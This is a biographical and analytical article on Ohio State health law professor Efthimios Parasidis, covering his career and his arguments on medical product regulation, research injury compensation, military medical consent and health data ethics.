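# Efthimios Parasidis: career and work in health law

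## Education, legal practice and appointment at Ohio State

Efthimios Parasidis is a professor of law and public health at Ohio State University in Columbus. He works in health law and bioethics, and his articles deal with how the US government oversees drugs, vaccines and medical devices, what researchers owe the people they study, how the armed forces use medicine on their members, and what others may do with patients' data. In 2018 he published a long article on the law of software that advises doctors about individual patients. According to *Efthimios Parasidis, B.A., MBE, J.D.*, his profile at Ohio State's Moritz College of Law, he has more than fifty publications, including a course book on research with human subjects. He also has a book on military medical ethics under contract with Oxford University Press.

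Parasidis practiced law before he taught at a university. Between 2000 and 2008 he worked for two large law firms and the State of New York, with a research year in Greece in between. Much of his legal work in this period concerned patents and other intellectual property. His curriculum vitae of April 2024, *Efthimios Parasidis*, gives the fullest dated account of those years.

### Education

Parasidis graduated magna cum laude from The College of New Jersey in 1997 with a BA in philosophy. In 2000 he completed a JD at the University of Pennsylvania's law school and a master's in bioethics at its medical school. He was in the first class of a joint program that Penn's law school and Center for Bioethics ran for students pursuing both degrees.

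While at Penn, he volunteered at the Penn Advocates Health Clinic, taught law to high school students and edited for a journal of international economic law. The law school gave him its public service award in 2000. In the summer of 1998 he interned for Alfred J. Lechner Jr., a federal trial judge in Newark, New Jersey. He spent the next summer at the law firm Jones Day, and that autumn he taught legal writing to Penn students taking the LLM, a postgraduate law degree.

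The first article on his list of publications appeared in 2001, the year after he graduated, and discussed compensation for people injured while taking part in research. He was by then a junior lawyer with an ordinary commercial caseload, so his interest in research ethics predates his academic career by several years.

### Legal practice

Parasidis was an associate in the litigation group of the law firm Jones Day's New York office from 2000 to 2003. He describes his cases there as intellectual property disputes, commercial disputes and mass torts, in which many people sue over harm from the same product or event.

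He spent 2003–2004 in Athens as a Fulbright Scholar, on a US government exchange program. He studied the law and ethics of informed consent, the principle that a doctor must explain a treatment and its risks before the patient agrees to it. The project examined consent in Greece and its place in the doctor-patient relationship. According to *Efthimios Parasidis, JD*, his profile on the Ohio State University College of Public Health site, the research covered both policies and practices. He wrote a report on the results for the Fulbright Foundation in 2004.

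From 2005 to 2007 Parasidis was an Assistant Attorney General of New York, under Eliot Spitzer and then Andrew Cuomo. He handled hundreds of the state's cases in state and federal courts, at trial and on appeal. Most were either claims under the state constitution or federal civil rights actions, in which a person argues that officials violated rights guaranteed by the US Constitution or a federal statute. This was his only post that dealt mainly with the limits of government power, a subject he returned to in his writing on vaccine mandates.

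Neither job formally involved bioethics, but he continued to work on it through the New York City Bar Association. He sat on its Bioethical Issues Committee from 2003 to 2006 and its Science and Law Committee from 2006 to 2008, and served on subcommittees on organ donation and DNA databases. In 2005 he also published an article on copyright in application program interfaces, the specifications that let one piece of software use another. It is the earliest work on his list to deal with software, and appeared thirteen years before the article on clinical decision support.

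His last full-time post in practice was at Dickstein Shapiro in New York, where he was a senior associate in the intellectual property group in 2007–2008. He advised clients on patents, copyrights and trademarks, and concentrated on patent litigation. He also helped with patent prosecution, which means applying for a patent and arguing with the patent office over what it should cover.

Parasidis never entirely gave up legal practice. From 2008 to 2014 he was chief legal officer of Global Health Outcomes, a health data start-up he co-founded. Since 2020 he has been of counsel to Salzano, Ettinger, Lampert & Wilson, a small New York firm, meaning that he has a continuing tie to the firm but is neither a partner nor an associate. He advises its clients on transactions, intellectual property protection and dispute resolution. His bar admissions reflect his years before Ohio. He is admitted in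 New York, New Jersey, three federal trial courts in those states, and two federal appeals courts, including the Federal Circuit, which hears the country's patent appeals.

### Academic posts

Parasidis spent 2008–2009, his first full academic year, as a visiting assistant professor of law at Hofstra University. Practicing lawyers often use such temporary posts to write the research that a permanent position requires, and Parasidis used his to write about patents in neuroscience. In 2008 the American Society of Law, Medicine & Ethics chose him as a Health Law Scholar for a paper on whether the law should allow patents on observations of neural activity, which he presented that October at Saint Louis University. The project then seems to have widened. By early 2009 he was giving talks that cited neuroscience as evidence that the rules on what can be patented are inconsistent, and in 2010 he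 published an article of nearly ninety pages that proposed a single framework for those rules.

Saint Louis University hired him in 2009 as an assistant professor, and he taught at its Center for Health Law Studies until 2013. In his first year he co-founded the law school's concentration in intellectual property. But after the 2010 patent article, he wrote about medical products, military medicine and research ethics, and rarely about patents.

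Parasidis moved to Ohio State in 2013 and has been there since. By his own account, he started as an assistant professor, became an associate professor in 2014 and Professor of Law and Public Health in 2018, and received the Chief Justice Thomas J. Moyer Professorship in 2022. Assistant professor is the usual entry rank on a US university's permanent track, and associate professor is the middle rank. One year between them is short, but he had already spent four years as an assistant professor in Saint Louis.

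All of these ranks came with a joint appointment, meaning that Parasidis held faculty posts in two parts of the university at once. One of the two is normally the home unit, which has the main responsibility for the professor's employment and promotion. Ohio State University lists the College of Law as Parasidis's home unit, and his office is in the law building. In the College of Public Health, he belongs to the division of Health Services Management and Policy, which deals with how health care is organized, run and paid for. Micah Berman, with whom he has written several pieces on Covid-19, has the reverse arrangement. The Moritz College of Law *Directory* lists Berman first under a named chair in public health and then as a professor of law. Parasidis has also had a looser tie to the College of Medicine since 2013, as a faculty affiliate of its Center for Bioethics.

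### The Moyer and Trott professorships

A named professorship is a title funded by a gift. The university invests the gift and uses the income to support the holder. The Moyer professorship honors a former chief justice of Ohio. According to *Michael E. Moritz College of Law*, Ohio State University's list of the law school's endowed posts, it dates from February 2012 and was funded by memorial gifts from Moyer's family, friends and colleagues.

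Parasidis now holds the Kara J. Trott Endowed Professorship in Law, for a term running from 15 November 2025 to 14 November 2030. The university's trustees approved the appointment on 4 December 2025, after the term had begun, as Ohio State University reported in *University leaders celebrate student-athletes’ classroom success* (2025). At the same meeting, they gave the Moyer professorship, which he previously held, to Colleen Settineri, who teaches legal writing and civil litigation. Her appointment also took effect on 15 November.

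There is some confusion over which of the three Trott professorships in law he holds. Kara Trott, who took a law degree at Ohio State in 1991, founded Quantum Health, a company that helps employees navigate their health benefits. Ohio State University announced in *Ohio State College of Law and School of Architecture receive $4M gift* that Trott gave $4 million to create the three law professorships and add to a fourth in architecture. One of the law professorships carries only Trott's name, and the other two also honor Lawrence Herman and Morgan E. Shipman, professors who had taught Trott.

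The December 2025 announcement and the university's list of endowed posts placed Parasidis in the Shipman post. The law school's directory, however, gives him the Trott title without Shipman's name and lists Anne Ralph, an associate dean, as the Shipman professor. In June 2026 the university listed his appointment again, in *Ohio State tuition and fees for new 2026-27 students locked in*, with the same dates but without Shipman's name. Most likely, the first announcement had the wrong title and the second corrected it.

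The first holder of the plain Trott post was Ruqaiijah Yearby. Her biography, *Ruqaiijah Yearby, J.D., M.P.H.*, describes research on structural racism in health care and vaccine allocation. Two holders in a row have therefore worked on health, but the terms of the gift do not require it. The head of the law school chooses the post's focus and may change it every five years.

### Teaching

Parasidis teaches health law, bioethics and intellectual property. He also teaches two first-year law courses, property and torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). Moritz College of Law also lists a seminar on law and political economy, which studies how legal rules distribute wealth and power. Parasidis lists several more specialized courses, including biotechnology law, the regulation of food and drugs, advising start-up companies, and health care law for managers. The last is for people who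 will run hospitals and clinics, and it fits his post in public health.

Parasidis published the second edition of the course book *The Ethics and Regulation of Research with Human Subjects* in 2015 with Carl Coleman, Jerry Menikoff and Jesse Goldner. He has lectured on bioethics to Ohio State's medical and public health students, and since 2019 he has been faculty adviser to the *Ohio State Technology Law Journal*. The law school's directory now lists eight fields for him, including privacy, public health, the subjects he teaches, and the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence and data. Outside the university, he sits on a research ethics committee of the National Institutes of Health and has advised the US Air Force and several public bodies that dealt with the Covid-19 pandemic.

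### Basic terms

Five terms come up throughout his work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the US agency that decides whether companies may sell drugs, vaccines and medical devices, and can act on those products after they go on sale. HIPAA is a 1996 federal law whose privacy rules bind health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their billing data, and the businesses that handle patient information for them. The Common Rule is the federal regulation that protects people in federally supported research. An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician or patient advice about a particular patient's care, such as a warning that two drugs interact badly or a heart attack risk score. It runs on clinical algorithms, the rules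 or statistical models that turn a patient's data into that advice.

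## Medical products and research ethics: his main arguments

Parasidis's main criticism of medical product regulation is that it lets companies sell products while important safety questions are still open and has a weak system for answering those questions later. He has applied this criticism to drugs, devices and vaccines since 2011. His work on research ethics is about people who bear medical risks for others, such as volunteers in experiments and soldiers under orders.

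### What is unknown when a product goes on sale

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US must normally give the FDA the results of adequate safety tests and "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Most of this evidence comes from clinical trials, which are often too small to reveal rare side effects and too short to reveal ones that develop slowly. The FDA therefore approves some drugs while asking the company to keep studying them. These studies can last up to ten years, according to Undark's *Approve First, Ask Questions Later*, and patients take the drug in the meantime.

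Parasidis and Kramer (2022) explain in *Compulsory Medical Device Registries* that the rules for medical devices are looser. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from tongue depressors in Class I to pacemakers in Class III. The strictest route to market, premarket approval, requires independent proof that a device is safe and effective, but only about 1% of devices take it. Under a quicker route, known as 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one the FDA has already cleared. This route was originally meant for simple products such as surgical gloves, but some high-risk devices now use it. A manufacturer can also sell a modified version of an approved high-risk device under a supplement to the old approval, generally without new trial data. Several heart devices sold this way were later withdrawn from the market for safety reasons, some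 after doctors had implanted them in hundreds of thousands of patients.

Parasidis and Kramer blame Congress for much of this. It has not given the FDA enough money to review more trial data. It also requires the agency to use the "least burdensome" appropriate means of evaluating a device, a rule that does not apply to drugs or vaccines. They write that Congress adopted the rule largely at the request of lobbyists and device manufacturers.

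### Surveillance after approval

Parasidis first set out his criticism at length in the 2011 article "Patients Over Politics: Addressing Legislative Failure in the Regulation of Medical Products." He and Kramer draw on it in their 2022 chapter. The FDA relies heavily on passive surveillance, which means it waits for others to report harm. Many never do, and the reports that arrive are often late or lack critical details. When the FDA orders a follow-up study of a device, the manufacturer often makes little progress or never finishes it. Parasidis and Kramer add that surveillance of drugs and vaccines is also inadequate.

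Parasidis's remedy, presented in a 2015 chapter, "The FDA's Public Health Imperative: An Increased Role for Active Post-Market Analysis", is active surveillance, in which regulators and researchers search health records, insurance claims and registries for signs of harm. The FDA would have to lead this work, and Congress would have to pay for it. The FDA can already order a company to run a trial after a drug's approval, but only when there is some sign of a serious risk, so that power is little help in finding dangers nobody has noticed.

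While Parasidis was developing the chapter, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Caronia* (December 2012) that the government could not use its drug labeling rules to prohibit a sales representative's truthful statements about off-label uses, as Krause recounts in *Truth, Falsity, and Fraud*. Off-label uses are those the FDA has not approved. Six months later Parasidis gave a talk on the need for active surveillance "in a Post-Caronia World". If companies may promote uses that the FDA has never reviewed, evidence from ordinary practice becomes more important.

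One objection is cost. Another is that data from ordinary care can mislead, because patients who receive a new product may be sicker or healthier than those who do not. Parasidis and his co-authors answer the first objection better than the second. They argue that registries cost less than clinical trials, and that demanding all the evidence before sale would keep useful products from patients for longer. Neither point makes it easier to tell whether the product caused a difference in patients' health.

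### The False Claims Act

Monitoring drugs already in use for harm, known as pharmacovigilance, also needs enforcement. In "The Future of Pharmacovigilance: Big Data and the False Claims Act" (2018), Parasidis turned to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly causes it to pay a false claim. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money. Because Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, pay for a large part of the country's prescriptions, a company that hid a drug's dangers could, in principle, owe the government a very large sum. Whistleblowers, the Justice Department and the courts would do the work, so it would not depend on the FDA's budget.

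Plaintiffs have already tried this. *Lessons from Risk Minimization FCA Cases* (2017), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, which writes from the industry's side, describes suits that accused companies of concealing safety data from the FDA or playing down a drug's risks to doctors. The main legal difficulty is showing that a claim for payment was false. In off-label cases, the government argues that the claim should not have been submitted because its programs do not cover the unapproved use. That argument fails when a doctor prescribes a drug for its approved use, even if the company hid a risk. The plaintiff must also show that the concealment mattered to the decision to pay. *Recent Appellate Decisions Suggest Significant Limits* (May, Kracov and Davar, 2014) had already reported that appeals courts were limiting how far the act could be used to enforce FDA rules. A plaintiff could reply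 that the FDA would have withdrawn the drug had it known the facts, but that is hard to prove.

### Device registries and consent

Parasidis's most detailed work on surveillance is about registries, which are databases that track everyone who receives a particular device. He wrote it with Daniel Kramer, a cardiology researcher at Harvard Medical School. The FDA can require a registry when it approves a device, and Medicare can refuse to pay for an implant unless the hospital enrolls the patient in the registry.

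Their main example is the national registry for implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. Two societies of heart specialists developed the registry with guidance from Medicare and the FDA. The registry began in 2005, after a trial showed that the devices prolonged life in a much wider group of patients with heart failure. Medicare agreed to cover more of these patients but wanted to know whether results in ordinary hospitals matched those in trials. It listed ten hypotheses to test, including whether complication rates differed between hospitals or manufacturers. Medicare asked only for data on its own patients, but most of the roughly 1,500 participating sites sent data on everyone.

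The registry eventually held more than a hundred items of information on each of over a million people, including details that identified them. The patients did not consent, could not opt out and could not see their own data. Medicare stopped requiring enrollment in 2018, but enrollment in a similar registry for heart valves inserted through a blood vessel was still compulsory when Parasidis and Kramer wrote.

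This was apparently legal. HIPAA lets hospitals disclose identifiable data without permission to monitor products that the FDA regulates, and the Common Rule does not count public health surveillance as research. For registry studies that do count as research, an IRB can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. Parasidis and Kramer doubt that compulsory registries meet the impracticability condition, because patients must already talk to a doctor and consent to the operation, and staff already interview valve patients about their quality of life for the registry.

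Parasidis and Kramer want doctors to explain the registry before the operation, including who sponsors it and how researchers will use the data. Registry operators would need new consent for uses beyond the original purpose, which patients could refuse. Operators would also give patients a way to track what happens to their data, and appoint a standing committee with an independent ethicist. Parasidis and Kramer want the law to hold operators and data users accountable for security and clear information.

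The main objection to asking patients for consent is that it takes time and some will refuse. If enough refuse, the registry no longer represents the people who receive the device. Kramer, Roe and Parasidis reply in *Informed consent and medical device registries* (2021) that many of these trade-offs are illusory. They argue that an honest consent process would build trust, involve patients in monitoring their own devices and make it easier to link the registry to other data. The argument is plausible, but they give no figures on how many patients would refuse.

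It is also unclear how much choice patients would have. In the 2022 chapter, Parasidis and Kramer say that the benefits of compulsory registries likely outweigh the risks, and they let patients opt out only of later uses. The 2021 piece suggests requiring doctors to inform patients and presenting participation as the default, which would normally allow patients to refuse. In a longer article on the ethics, *Informed consent and compulsory medical device registries*, Kramer and Parasidis also ask what registries lose by not seeking consent.

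### Vaccine injuries

In "Recalibrating Vaccination Laws" (2017), Parasidis applied his criticism of surveillance to the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Congress passed the act after lawsuits over a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Most of the suits failed, but a few juries awarded large sums and many manufacturers left the market. By the end of 1984 only one company still made the vaccine, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2019), a health law center at Harvard. The act protected manufacturers from most suits and created a federal program to compensate injured people.

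The act also requires health care providers to report injuries after vaccination, but the vast majority do not. The Regulatory Review's *The Need for Vaccine Regulation Overhaul* outlines Parasidis's remedies. Regulators would fine providers who failed to report, or reduce what insurers pay them for vaccinating. Manufacturers would have to monitor their vaccines after sale and tell the FDA immediately if testing showed an imminent or substantial threat to patients.

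He would also make compensation easier to get. An injured person now files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims and, unless the injury is on an official list, must prove that the vaccine caused it. That usually takes expert witnesses and extensive medical records, and the government can still argue that something else caused the injury. Parasidis writes that the overwhelming majority of patients get nothing. According to the program's own figures, however, most recent cases have ended in payment, usually through a settlement. Under his proposal, which would require Congress to amend the act, a petitioner would need only credible evidence that the vaccine caused the injury, and the government would then have to prove that it did not. Parasidis expects that the risk of paying more would encourage the government to study vaccine injuries.

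The usual objection to wider liability, that manufacturers will stop making vaccines, is weak against Parasidis's compensation plan because the government would defend the claims. It applies more to the monitoring duty, which would raise manufacturers' costs. Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine* (2026), an opinion piece against a Senate bill on vaccine liability, reports that the number of manufacturers fell from 26 in 1967 to 17 in 1980 and that five companies dominate the US market today. A lower standard of proof would also mean paying some people whose illness had another cause. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the program is meant to identify the cause correctly or to be generous to people who may have been hurt by following public advice.

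### Covid-19 authorizations and mandates

In an emergency, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), which allows the sale of a product it has not approved. The agency need only reasonably believe that the product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks, provided there is no adequate approved alternative. *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021) examines the first thirteen months of the pandemic, when the FDA issued more than 400 EUAs for tests, drugs, vaccines, ventilators and other products.

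They found that the quality of these products varied widely. Some were essential to the response, and others came off the market because they proved unsafe or ineffective. One of their case studies was hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. The FDA authorized it as a Covid-19 treatment in March 2020 and withdrew the authorization in June. They also criticized the Trump administration for pressuring health agencies, and the FDA for appearing to give in. In some cases, the FDA issued an emergency use authorization shortly after the White House publicly urged it to.

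Parasidis and his co-authors say this pressure reduced public trust in the health agencies. The evidence they cite is mixed. In one Gallup poll, only 58% of Americans were willing to take an authorized vaccine, but that was up from 50% two months earlier. Ramachandran (2025) raised a similar concern about politics after the pandemic, warning in written testimony to a Senate committee that policies favoring industry and politics were overshadowing scientific integrity at the FDA.

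Parasidis and his co-authors recommend more rigorous studies before an EUA and better monitoring after it. The FDA could do some of this under its existing powers, but other changes would need Congress. They accept that the FDA faced a dilemma, because delay also leads to deaths in a pandemic, but point out that an early EUA can itself slow research. Patients who can get a treatment outside a trial have less reason to join one, so doctors may take longer to learn whether it works. When Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2020) presented the project at a symposium, they also drew attention to the broad legal protection that the PREP Act, a separate law, gives companies in an emergency. People harmed by a product backed by less evidence therefore also have less chance of suing.

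A related dispute was whether anyone could require people to take a vaccine that had only an emergency use authorization (EUA). The statute says recipients must be told that they can accept or refuse the product, and of any consequences of refusing. Parasidis and Kesselheim (2021) wrote in February, in *Assessing The Legality of Mandates for Vaccines*, that the legality of such mandates was unclear. Few other academics expressed doubts at the time. That same month, Reiss (2021) agreed in *Can Employers Mandate a Vaccine Under Emergency Use Authorization?* that employers were taking a legal risk, but thought they had good arguments.

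Legal opinion soon moved against the view that an EUA made vaccine mandates unlawful. In June a federal judge in Texas dismissed a challenge by hospital employees, and in July the Justice Department concluded that the statute required only that people receive the information. Network for Public Health Law's *COVID-19 Vaccine and Employer Mandates* (2021) also rejected that view. The FDA fully approved the first Covid-19 vaccine that August, which made the question much less important in practice.

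### Compensation for injured research subjects

US rules do not require anyone to treat or compensate people injured in research. In studies with more than minimal risk, researchers only have to tell participants whether care or compensation is available. Consent forms may not ask participants to give up their legal rights, or appear to do so.

For his 2001 article on the subject, Parasidis collected the policies of 127 research institutions by email and from websites in 2000. Twelve years later he joined a team led by David Resnik, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, to see what had changed. For *Research-Related Injury Compensation Policies of U.S. Research Institutions* (2014), the team sought policies from 199 of the best-funded US research institutions and obtained 169. Two people independently sorted the policies by what the institutions promised, and the team reclassified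 the 2000 policies in the same way. The team counted an offer as compensation only if the institution would at least pay for immediate medical care.

| Policy | 2000 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 56.1% | 51.2% |
| At the institution's discretion | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Subject to conditions | 31.8% | 36.9% |
| Unconditional | 0.9% | 3.8% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In 2012 only two institutions covered anything beyond immediate medical care, such as lost wages. About a fifth had consent forms that might lead people to think they had given up the right to sue. This figure is less certain than the others because the two readers disagreed about the wording of one policy in five.

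The overall figure of about half also includes many universities without a medical school, which do less dangerous research. Among institutions involved in clinical research, 32% offered no compensation, compared with 81% of the rest. The 2000 data are also weaker because they cover only about a third of the institutions approached.

Resnik and colleagues concluded that institutions were unlikely to change without government pressure and that policymakers should consider a national compensation policy. Such a policy would take legislation or new federal rules. Written policies may make the situation look worse than it is. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some institutions pay injured people without having promised to, out of compassion or to avoid a lawsuit. But a volunteer cannot rely on such payments when deciding whether to take part.

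US rules still do not require compensation for injured research participants, although most other countries with research rules do, according to *Research Participant Bill of Rights* (2025). In Truthdig's *For Participants Harmed in Clinical Trials, an Imperfect Safety Net*, Resnik said he knew of no data newer than the 2012 survey. Parasidis spoke about injury compensation in 2023 at a National Academies workshop on research with pregnant and breastfeeding women. Jerry Menikoff, a co-author of his course book, headed the federal office that oversees the Common Rule when the book's second edition came out.

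### Service members as a vulnerable population

Consent is harder to protect when the person asked to give it is under military command. Federal research rules call for extra safeguards for groups such as children and prisoners, who may be unable to refuse freely. In several works, including the 2014 chapter "Classifying Military Personnel as a Vulnerable Population" and a long 2016 article, Parasidis has asked whether service members should be one of these groups.

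He and his co-authors recount the history behind this question in their study of EUAs. Just before the Gulf War of 1991, the FDA issued a rule letting the armed forces give troops unapproved products without their consent. Service members challenged the rule in court and lost. Some researchers later suggested that two of these products, a drug against nerve gas and a botulism vaccine, had contributed to the chronic illness that many veterans developed. The FDA revoked the rule in 1999.

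By then the Defense Department was vaccinating all 2.5 million active and reserve troops against anthrax. The FDA had approved the vaccine for anthrax caught through the skin, but the military feared inhaled anthrax. The military discharged at least 24 people for refusing the vaccine in the program's first two years, and by 2002 the Air Force alone had brought more than 100 disciplinary cases. A federal court stopped the program in 2003 because the military had neither obtained consent nor asked the president to waive it. Eight days later the FDA declared the vaccine effective against inhaled anthrax as well, but the court threw out that decision because the agency had not followed its own procedures. Congress created the emergency use authorization (EUA) in 2004. The FDA issued the first one for the anthrax vaccine, which let the program resume.

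The military's main objection was that letting soldiers refuse would undermine readiness and discipline, but the court rejected that argument. Changing the research rules, which the federal agencies that share the Common Rule would have to do, presents a more practical difficulty. The Defense Department treated anthrax vaccination as protection for its troops, so research safeguards would have applied only if someone had first established that the program was research.

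Parasidis has also advised the military on these matters. From 2016 to 2019 he consulted on an Air Force project that sequenced the protein-coding parts of service members' DNA. He co-wrote a 2020 article on what airmen and their health care providers thought of such testing, and in 2021 he and Maxwell Mehlman published one on predictive genetic testing by the military. Since 2021 he has been on the ethics and law team of Measuring Biological Aptitude, a program run by DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research.

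He won a three-year grant for research on this theme in 2014. His book *America's Military Biomedical Complex* was under contract with Oxford University Press by April 2024 but does not seem to have been published yet.

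## Health data: the case for ethics review and a data protection agency

The device registries that Parasidis studied get their data from hospitals, which HIPAA covers. Many other organizations that hold people's health information fall outside HIPAA. To deal with them, Parasidis called in 2019 for ethics reviews of projects that use health data and in 2023 for a federal data protection agency.

Parasidis already had some experience with health data. From 2010 to 2013 he served on a working group that helped create Missouri's health information exchange, a network through which hospitals and clinics share patients' records. In 2017 and 2018 he gave talks on data privacy and ethics at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, and at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

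Parasidis, Pike and McGraw (2019) proposed the ethics reviews in *A Belmont Report for Health Data*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2019. The title refers to the Belmont Report, the 1979 US statement of ethical principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Elizabeth Pike, a lawyer at HHS, had worked with Parasidis on the survey of injury compensation policies. Deven McGraw, also a lawyer, worked at Ciitizen, a health data company in California.

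### What HIPAA leaves out

Because HIPAA binds only certain organizations, it covers a blood pressure reading in a doctor's file but usually not the same reading in a fitness app. Parasidis and colleagues list social media platforms, wellness apps, smartphones, life insurers, retailers, credit card companies and search engines among the companies and products HIPAA does not cover. Yet Spector-Bagdady and Price (2023) report in *Translating Commercial Health Data Privacy Ethics into Change* that the vast majority of Americans think HIPAA stops health apps from selling their data.

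HIPAA also places no limits on deidentified data (records without names and other identifying details), whoever holds them. In 2018 Facebook tried to buy deidentified patient records and match them with its own user data to build health profiles of its users, which HIPAA did not forbid. Some companies sell health information openly. *Ethical Responsibilities for Companies That Process Personal Data* (McCoy, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes a data broker that sold lists of people under labels such as "alcoholism sufferers" and "rape sufferers".

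HIPAA also does not require anyone to review whether it is ethical to collect or use the data. US law requires an ethics review when research on living people falls under the Common Rule, or when a company or researcher intends a study to support an application to the FDA. A company that studies its own customers with its own money often meets neither condition. In 2012 Facebook researchers altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see how this affected their emotions. *Exploring Ethics* recounts that they relied on the site's general terms of service for consent. Journals typically require an ethics review before they publish such work, but this does not affect a company that keeps its results private.

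Parasidis and his co-authors were also concerned about life insurance. Some insurers were moving to contracts that required customers to wear devices that monitored their health continuously. The insurer could raise a customer's premium based on the data, but had no duty to warn the customer about a health problem. Medical care can suffer too, because patients who fear for their privacy may avoid doctors or hide relevant facts from them.

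### The limits of consent

Newer privacy laws, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act, emphasize notice, consent and the right to have data deleted. Parasidis and colleagues consider notice and consent essential but insufficient. People want the product, so they click "agree" without reading the terms. The law then leaves each user to judge whether a company's practices are ethical, and many users lack the time and expertise.

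They support their claim that most Europeans simply accept a company's privacy terms with an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which is rather thin evidence. Other evidence is consistent with the claim, however. According to Spector-Bagdady and Price, only about one consumer in a thousand visits a website's terms of service, and the median time for reading a privacy policy is 29 seconds. McCoy and colleagues cite an estimate, by then more than ten years old, that reading every privacy policy a person comes across online would take about 250 hours a year.

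McCoy and colleagues also argue that even if everyone read the terms, individual consent could not justify the effects on other people. One person's data can reveal things about relatives, friends or people of the same age and background, who never agreed to anything.

Parasidis's position can be reconciled with his work on device registries, where he wanted more consent. A registry patient can discuss the choice with a doctor, while an app user is only asked to click a button accepting a long legal document.

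He and his co-authors still want companies to improve how they ask users for permission. Companies would explain their practices in plain language, make the more private settings the default, and put a short summary of the main terms above a link to the details. Users could refuse data collection and still use the product. These changes might not make people more cautious. Spector-Bagdady and Price cite research in which users given finer control over their data shared more of it.

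### Two tests of fairness

Because consent is not enough, Parasidis and colleagues would also judge what an organization does with the data. To be fair to individuals, a use must match people's reasonable expectations and be reasonably foreseeable from the setting in which the organization collected the data. To be fair to society, it must serve the public good and not cause or worsen inequities.

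Their main example is a workplace wellness program, through which an employer tries to improve its workers' health. The employer may fairly use the data to design better wellness options, since that is what the program is for. Selling the data to marketers or political operatives, or using it to decide on promotions or bonuses, would probably fail the test of fairness to individuals. They apply the same reasoning to wearable devices. Researchers may fairly use the data to study health outcomes, but using it for surveillance unrelated to health would be unethical.

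They illustrate fairness to society with data on social conditions that affect health, such as income and housing. Officials may use this data to plan public health programs, but insurers should not use it to set premiums or exclude whole neighborhoods from coverage. By the same logic, an employer that used wellness data to charge sicker workers more for insurance could be acting unfairly even if it announced the policy in advance.

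One weakness of relying on users' expectations is that companies help shape them. If enough apps sell their users' data, users will come to expect it, and the practice will look fairer. The two tests can also conflict. Parasidis and his co-authors approve of searching social media posts for signs of disease outbreaks and other public health problems, although many users would not expect it. They cite a survey in which people cared more about why their health data was used than about who used it, and most people accept public health and medical research as purposes. That makes the conflict less serious in this case but does not settle which test should prevail in others.

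The article argues that concerns about data should now lead to ethical guidance for data, just as abuses in research led the US to write down ethical principles for experiments in the Belmont Report. Despite its title, it does not apply the report's principles one by one. Pike later wrote that the Belmont Report was "generally ill-suited" to modern networks of data. McCoy and colleagues disagree. They accept that individual informed consent does not transfer well to data, but they think the underlying principles do, and they regard the Common Rule as evidence that such principles can support lasting policy.

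### Who would carry out the reviews

Parasidis and colleagues consider several bodies that could apply these standards. Some hospitals and data brokers already have a data ethics officer, who looks at ethical problems beyond compliance with HIPAA. Parasidis and colleagues knew of only a handful of such organizations and of no studies on whether the officers made a difference. For the role to work, the officer has to recognize problems and explain them well, and the employer has to be willing to act on the advice.

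Federal agencies are expected to use disclosure review boards, which check plans to release data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that these boards consider ethical as well as legal issues. But the boards do not examine how an agency collects data or uses it internally, so they would miss a case like the employer who uses wellness data to decide on promotions.

Universities could instead ask their IRBs, or the boards that monitor data and safety in clinical trials, to review data projects that do not legally need review. IRBs already exist and have experience with research ethics, but they would need a much wider mandate and more expertise. *Ethical use of big data for healthy communities and a strong nation*, which is about the military health system, likewise says that most IRBs know more about complying with HIPAA than about data science or cybersecurity.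 It also warns that extra layers of review can delay projects.

The last option is a new kind of committee, the data ethics review board, which public bodies and private companies could set up. It would review projects that collect, analyze, share or sell health data. Its members could include the project's developers, data analysts, ethicists and representatives of the people whose data the project uses. They would weigh the benefits and risks, consider the effect on society, and check the rules on access, privacy and security. This board would cover far more than a disclosure review board and would not depend on one employee. *Unintended Consequences of Data Sharing Under the Meaningful Use Program* proposes a similar independent board, modeled on an IRB, for data that doctors send to the government.

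Parasidis and his co-authors acknowledge that an organization can "capture" its own reviewers, so that they protect it instead of the people whose data it holds. Critics already say this of IRBs. The risk seems particularly high when a company's review board includes the project's own developers. Parasidis and his co-authors would let courts examine whether a review's findings were legitimate and whether the organization followed reasonable recommendations. This would give a board's advice some legal force, but they do not say who could bring a case. People who do not know what a company has done with their data are unlikely to sue.

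Spector-Bagdady and Price recount law professor Carl Schneider's argument that the IRB system is unaccountable and inconsistent and has largely failed. If Schneider is right, creating similar boards for data would spread the same faults to a much larger field.

It is also unclear why companies would agree to a review. Parasidis and his co-authors would ideally like the law to require everyone who handles health data to assess the ethics of what they do. Until then, they write, regulators could issue guidance and organizations could act voluntarily. They argue that reviews cost money but would make people more willing to share data by building trust and preventing a public backlash. Spector-Bagdady and Price are less hopeful about voluntary action. In one survey, 81% of Americans said the risks of companies collecting their data outweighed the benefits, but people still give up their data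 for convenience or savings, so a company gains little by protecting it.

### A federal data protection agency

In "The Urgent Need for a U.S. Data Protection Agency", published in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2023, Parasidis turned from reviews within organizations to the federal government. A data protection agency enforces rules on personal data across industries. European Union countries have such agencies. The United States is one of the few democracies without one at the federal level, according to *The U.S. Urgently Needs a Data Protection Agency*, a campaign page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

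A regulator of this kind would be independent of the companies it oversees and could investigate without waiting for someone to sue. It would therefore guard against capture better than a company's own board, though not completely, since industry and politicians also put pressure on regulators. Parasidis has often complained of such pressure on the FDA.

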